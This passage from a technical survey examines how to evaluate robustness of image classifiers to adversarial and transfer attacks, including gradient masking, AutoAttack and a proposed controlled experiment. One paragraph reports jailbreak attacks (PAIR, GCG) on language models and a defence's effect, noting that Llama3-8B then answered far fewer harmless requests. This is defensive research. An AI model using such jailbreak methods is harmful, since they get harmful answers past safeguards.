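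Recent tests confirm that a model can score well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and still be weak against attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests on ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Robustness in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower on average than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and $\ell_\infty$-trained models were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks.

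Methods that train for several norms are improving slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each input to the specialised parts best suited to it. Its union accuracy over $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-100 was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for ERMC and 15.2% for MSD, two earlier multi-norm methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the three methods reached 39.7%, 37.5% and 35.8% respectively. Robust CurveMoE's clean accuracy on that subset was 73.6%, so an attacker who can choose any of the three norms would still fool it on nearly half of the images it normally gets right.

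Union scores are hard to compare across papers because the budgets vary. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The $\ell_1$ budget is 12 in both, but the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 2/255 in one and 8/255 in the other.

*Generalist++* (2025) lists a "union" score of 55.67% for a ResNet-18, but this is the average of the network's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks (46.24%) and $\ell_2$ attacks (65.09%). A true union score measures accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm, so it can't exceed the lower of the two, 46.24%.

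Adding attacks to the training mixture can reduce the protection a model already has. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which alter properties such as colour or orientation instead of adding noise. The experiment started from an $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 model and trained it for three more epochs on one attack at a time. Training on norm-limited noise improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to noise.

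Most of these studies attack the target directly, so their scores estimate the worst case in each norm. A transfer attacker can switch norms just as easily by running an $\ell_1$ attack on the source model. Low union accuracy shows that harmful sparse perturbations exist for the target, but it doesn't measure how often an attack using another model's gradients would find them.

### Mixed perturbations for language models

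Attackers can get a language model to answer a harmful request by rewording it or appending a string of optimised characters. *MixAT* (2025) describes a training method that rewords each harmful request and then slightly shifts the numbers with which the model represents the words. The method was tested against PAIR, an attack that rewords requests repeatedly and wasn't used in training. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 55.0% of the time after training on the numerical shifts alone and never after training on the mixture. On Llama3-8B, its success fell from 70.0% to 2.5%. Combining rewordings and shifts in the same example worked better than training on them in separate examples, which left PAIR's success at 15.0% on Zephyr-7B and 25.0% on Llama3-8B. The mixture didn't help consistently against GCG, the attack that appends characters. Across four models, GCG's success stayed the same on two,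 fell from 12.5% to 7.5% on one and rose from 7.5% to 22.5% on Llama3-8B, where adding GCG examples to the training reduced it to 2.5%. The mixture therefore helped against a new attack that resembled the rewordings in training, but not consistently against a different kind of attack. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. Llama3-8B also became less willing to answer harmless requests, complying with 98.0% of a test set before the training and only 40.0% after it.

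## How can a reported gain in transfer robustness be checked?

A defence's transfer accuracy can rise because the test attacks were weak, or because something other than the training perturbations changed. Either can raise it by more than the few percentage points usually claimed for more varied perturbation directions.

### Test for gradient masking

A defender has the model's weights, so the natural first check is a white-box attack with more PGD steps and random restarts. If accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets longer, the shorter attack was too weak. But extra steps can't help much if the attack is maximising an unsuitable loss.

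Croce and Hein explain how this happens in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Suppose a model gives four classes the scores 6, 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, with a probability of 97%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not change the model's decisions, but the computer would round the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD would then have no direction to follow, and the model would look robust.

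Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is $-(6-2)/(6-1)=-0.8$, with or without the multiplication. It is positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

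AutoAttack runs four attacks. The first two use a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a form of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square, is query-based. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

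The table compares three CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial interpolation is a defence that Zhang and Xu published in 2020.

| Accuracy | PGD training | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the defence's authors | 47.0% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Under PGD with cross-entropy | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.4% |
| Under PGD with DLR | 46.0% | 49.0% | 49.4% |
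| Under PGD with DLR aimed at nine classes | 44.3% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| Under Square | 53.1% | 59.1% | 66.9% |
| Under AutoAttack | 44.0% | 36.6% | 36.5% |

Changing the loss barely affects the PGD-trained network's accuracy, whereas it lowers the other two defences' accuracy by 27 and 34 points. Both had seemed far better than PGD training but turned out to be worse. Square uses no gradients, yet it lowered their accuracy more than PGD with cross-entropy did, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. These cases weren't unusual, since accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure for all but one of 49 models, and more than 10 points below it for 13 of them.

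A good transfer score can't replace this test. A model trained with feature scattering passed the usual check for gradient masking because it was more accurate under transferred PGD than under white-box PGD. Masking had still weakened the white-box attack, but not enough to make it weaker than the transfer attack.

A poor AutoAttack score doesn't refute a transfer gain either. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that defences designed to withstand AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better, and suggest using white-box robustness as a proxy. But PubDef resists transfer attacks despite having no white-box robustness. A low white-box score does show that the protection depends on transfer attacks continuing to miss perturbations that would fool the model. The ensemble-trained ImageNet networks lost most of their protection when transfer attacks improved.

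### Include robust sources and report the worst case

An evaluation that uses only ordinary source models can get the ranking of two defences backwards. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 architectures adversarially. For the transfer test they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each with both ordinary and adversarial training. They computed the perturbations with MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input. The table gives average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255:

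| Source models | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training raised a target's accuracy against transfer attacks by 15 points when the attacks came from ordinary source models, but lowered it by 13 points when the source models were also adversarially trained. The pattern held across model designs. Convolutional networks did worst, keeping only 9.0% accuracy when both source and target had adversarial training.

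The reversal is probably due in part to the large perturbation budget. The targets' mistakes on clean images, which adversarial training tends to increase, also lower these accuracies. Mądry and colleagues' network, tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, was far more robust to attacks transferred from a separately trained copy that had also undergone adversarial training.

Djilani and colleagues tested ImageNet defences at 4/255, the budget that the RobustBench ranking uses, and found them much harder to fool. The LGV attack succeeded 87.39% of the time on an ordinary target but only 2.17% of the time on a network that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially in 2020. Robust sources still made a difference, adding 6.49 points to the success rate on average across attacks and targets. With recent robust models as sources, the success of one attack, BASES, against the most robust targets rose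 from 1.26% to 12.55%. (BASES adjusts the weight of each source by querying the target, so it isn't a transfer attack in the strict sense.)

Averaging results over source models can hide as much as leaving some of those models out. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fake images. They used each detector to perturb 2,000 fakes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on all the other detectors.

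They used two attacks. One was AutoAttack without the DLR, which needs a third class and so can't be used on a detector that only separates real from fake. The other, CW-EOT, averages gradients over randomly rotated, shifted, scaled and noisy copies of the image. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector that supplied the gradient. On other detectors, the success rate depended heavily on how the sources were combined:

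| Choice of source | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Best dissimilar detector for each image | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Best of all other detectors for each image | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

A dissimilar detector has a different network design from the target and hasn't trained on all of the target's fakes. The rates rise so steeply because different sources fool the target on different images. If three sources each fool a target on 20 of 100 images, the average success rate is 20%, but together they could fool it on as many as 60.

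The higher rates are upper bounds, because the attacker could reach them only by knowing which source works for each image. When the target had trained on a single kind of fake, the dissimilar group contained 30 detectors, so two attacks gave the attacker 60 attempts per image, while a strict transfer attacker gets only one. The most relevant number for a strict transfer attacker is the success rate of the single best source over the whole test set, which is how Sitawarin and colleagues scored PubDef. The best result for each image is also worth reporting, because some attackers can submit many images and need only one to work.

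A long list of sources isn't enough if they are all alike in some way that makes them weak. After matching pairs of detectors on their other characteristics, Mamede and colleagues measured how much each shared trait added to the success rate:

| Trait shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Pretraining | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
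| Training images | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

A test that varies only the architecture could therefore miss the sources that matter most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector once and didn't defend any of them, so the order of the traits might differ for adversarially trained targets.

The test sources should also be new to the defence, which they weren't for the most varied training of Serrano and colleagues.

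### Match the attack to its source

A different attack can reverse the ranking of two defences, even when the source model stays the same. In their 2026 benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source for gradient-based attacks with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the attacks' success rates against an adversarially trained network and against HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it.

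| Attack on ResNet-50 | HGD | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| Ten-step FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| Ten-step FGSM with momentum | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| The same with variance tuning | 47.5% | 41.9% |
| GRA | 73.6% | 49.7% |

Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. HGD looks much safer than adversarial training under the plain ten-step attack but is much less safe under GRA.

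The adversarially trained network's high error rates under weak attacks are also misleading, because they include images it would have misclassified without an attack. If this network misclassified 37% of clean images, like the adversarially trained ImageNet baseline in the PubDef experiments, then the first three attacks added only about three percentage points to its error rate.

Wang and colleagues found that some newer attacks fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions, so picking the newest attack doesn't solve the problem. For example, VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM had average success rates of 32.3% and 36.3% across 13 networks and defences, while the older momentum attack averaged 38.3%.

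Settings that strengthen an attack on an ordinary source can also weaken it on a robust one. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, studied input diversity, a popular addition to transfer attacks. At each attack step, it shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it back to its original size before computing the gradient. They compared ten-step momentum attacks on ImageNet with and without this change, at a budget of 16/255. These are average success rates against four ordinary targets:

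| Source | Without resizing | With resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Resizing strengthened attacks from the ordinary source by 14.6 points but weakened attacks from the robust source by 10.3. Leaving it on when attacking from the robust source would therefore raise the targets' measured accuracy from 24.0% to 34.3%. That error is several times larger than the transfer gain reported for PDA-AT.

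Jiang and Chen propose that resizing has two effects. It shifts the gradient away from the direction that would work best on the original image, and it averages out some of the gradient's noise. An ordinary network's gradient is noisy, so the benefit of averaging outweighs the harm from the shift. An adversarially trained network's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing mostly just shifts it away from the best direction. Their measurements of gradient noise fit this explanation, but they present it only as a candidate.

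The effect varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, two robust sources lost 8.4 and 7.1 points with resizing at every step. An ordinary source gained 3.9 points when the attack resized 40% of the time and almost nothing when it always resized. On CIFAR-100, the effect was within 1.5 points of zero, and robust and ordinary sources no longer changed in opposite directions. The ImageNet targets were all undefended, and the harm varied a lot between them, so it is hard to predict how large the harm would be against a defended target.

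An evaluator can avoid the issue by running every source with and without resizing and keeping the stronger result. Jiang and Chen also built a test that uses the consistency of a source's gradients to decide when to resize, but they found no advantage over checking whether the source was adversarially trained.

### Remove other causes of the gain

A model can become much harder to fool with transfer attacks without training on perturbed images. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and changed only ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They attacked the networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using both the Square attack with 500 queries per image and a transfer attack that combined ten source models.

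| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (their default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The lowest learning rate raised transfer accuracy by 48 percentage points but halved accuracy under the Square attack. On ImageNet, the gain was smaller and clean accuracy fell more. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised transfer accuracy from 11% to 20% and reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

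Zimmer and Karame attribute the transfer gain to two changes in the target model. A lower learning rate increased the curvature of the target's loss, and it reduced the typical cosine between the target's gradient and a source model's gradient from about 0.25 towards zero. Their mathematical bound on transfer, which they present as support for both explanations, supports only the change in gradient direction, because greater curvature of the target's loss raises the bound rather than lowering it.

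All ten source models used the default settings, so an attacker who trained one with the defender's low learning rate might do better. Adversarial training reached about 69% accuracy under transfer attacks and 68% under the Square attack, compared with 51% and 30% for the best-tuned single network.

These experiments used ordinary training, and the settings might matter less in adversarial training. A comparison between defences still needs to rule them out as the cause of a reported gain. The simplest way is to give each method the same number of trials over the same range of settings, and choose between trials without using results on the test attacks.

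Clean accuracy is easier to account for. PDA-AT's lead under transfer attacks was about as large as its apparent lead on clean images. A fairer comparison uses only images that both models classify correctly without an attack.

The choice of images can change the result. When Jiang and Chen counted only images that each target originally classified correctly, the harm from resizing grew from 10.3 to 12.1 points.

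Methods such as PDA-AT also train on several perturbed copies of each image, and the number of examples in an update can itself affect transfer. When Zimmer and Karame increased the batch size from 128 to 2,048 images, the transfer accuracy of groups of networks that average their outputs rose from almost zero to about 26%. Extra images and extra copies of the same image can both make updates less noisy, though they aren't equivalent. A baseline therefore needs the same number of perturbed copies and gradient computations as the new method.

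### An experiment that isolates diversity

Deng and colleagues' entropy-weight experiment nearly isolated diversity, but a larger weight made the perturbations weaker as well as more spread out. A cleaner experiment would change how the perturbations of one image relate to each other while keeping each one's strength fixed.

PGD's random start makes this possible. Suppose a researcher trains ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Each update uses four perturbed copies of every image, and the arms differ as follows:

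| Arm | Starting points of the four copies | Attack steps per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One point for all four, kept for the whole run | 7 |
| Shared | One point for all four, redrawn every epoch | 7 |
| Partly shared | Each pixel value has a 70% chance of coming from a shared point | 7 |
| Independent | Four separate random points | 7 |
| Long attack | One point for all four, redrawn every epoch | 28, computed once |

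In the partly shared arm, each copy gets new random values for the pixels that don't come from the shared point. Two starting points then have a cosine similarity of about 0.49, compared with 1 in the shared arm and 0 in the independent arm.

In every arm, each starting point on its own is uniformly random in the cube. For a given set of weights, a single seven-step perturbation therefore has the same expected strength in the shared, partly shared and independent arms. These arms differ only in how similar the four perturbations are to one another. The fixed arm also removes the variety between epochs that ordinary PGD training provides. If networks overfit to a narrow set of perturbations, as Serbes and Baytaş argue, the overfitting should be clearest in this arm.

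Every arm also uses the same amount of computation. Four seven-step attacks need 28 gradient computations per image, as does one 28-step attack. Updating the weights on four copies brings the total to 32 in every arm. The shared arm repeats the same attack four times, which is wasteful but keeps the comparison fair. The 28-step attack tests whether a defender would do better to use that computation on a stronger perturbation.

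Two measurements would confirm that the training arms differ as intended. One is the average cosine similarity between the final perturbations of the same image, since PGD could reach similar perturbations from different starting points. The other is the average loss the perturbations cause, both on the network being trained and on a separate, fixed network. If the loss differs between arms at the same point in training, the comparison can't separate the effect of perturbation strength from the effect of diversity.

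After training, the researcher would measure:

- clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack
- transfer accuracy against new source models with ordinary, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and corruption training
- transfer accuracy against a second network trained with the same arm's recipe

The transfer attacks should include momentum PGD and GRA, each with and without resizing. The main result would be accuracy under the strongest single combination of source and attack, reported with the worst result for each image and the overall average. All arms should use the same unsmoothed labels. Each arm should also get an equal search over learning rates, because independent copies may also make the updates less noisy.

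The expected differences are small, so one run per arm is not enough. If transfer accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five runs per arm give a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between two arms. The limited size of the test set adds to this. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of images, the added standard error is about one point with a sample of 1,000 images and 0.3 points with the full 10,000.

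If variety helps specifically against transfer, accuracy against transfer attacks from new sources should be higher in the independent arm than in the shared arm, while AutoAttack accuracy should be about the same in both. If both accuracies are higher in the independent arm, variety has made the network more robust in general. If only the long attack helps, the gain comes from stronger perturbations rather than more varied ones.

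The same idea works for perturbations from other models. With four fixed source models, the researcher would train four networks, each on four perturbations from a different source, and a fifth network on one perturbation from each source. Together, the first four networks train on the same mix of perturbations as the fifth, so stronger perturbations can't explain a difference between the fifth network's robustness and the average of the other four. The fifth should also be more robust than the best of the four, since otherwise a defender could use that network's source alone.
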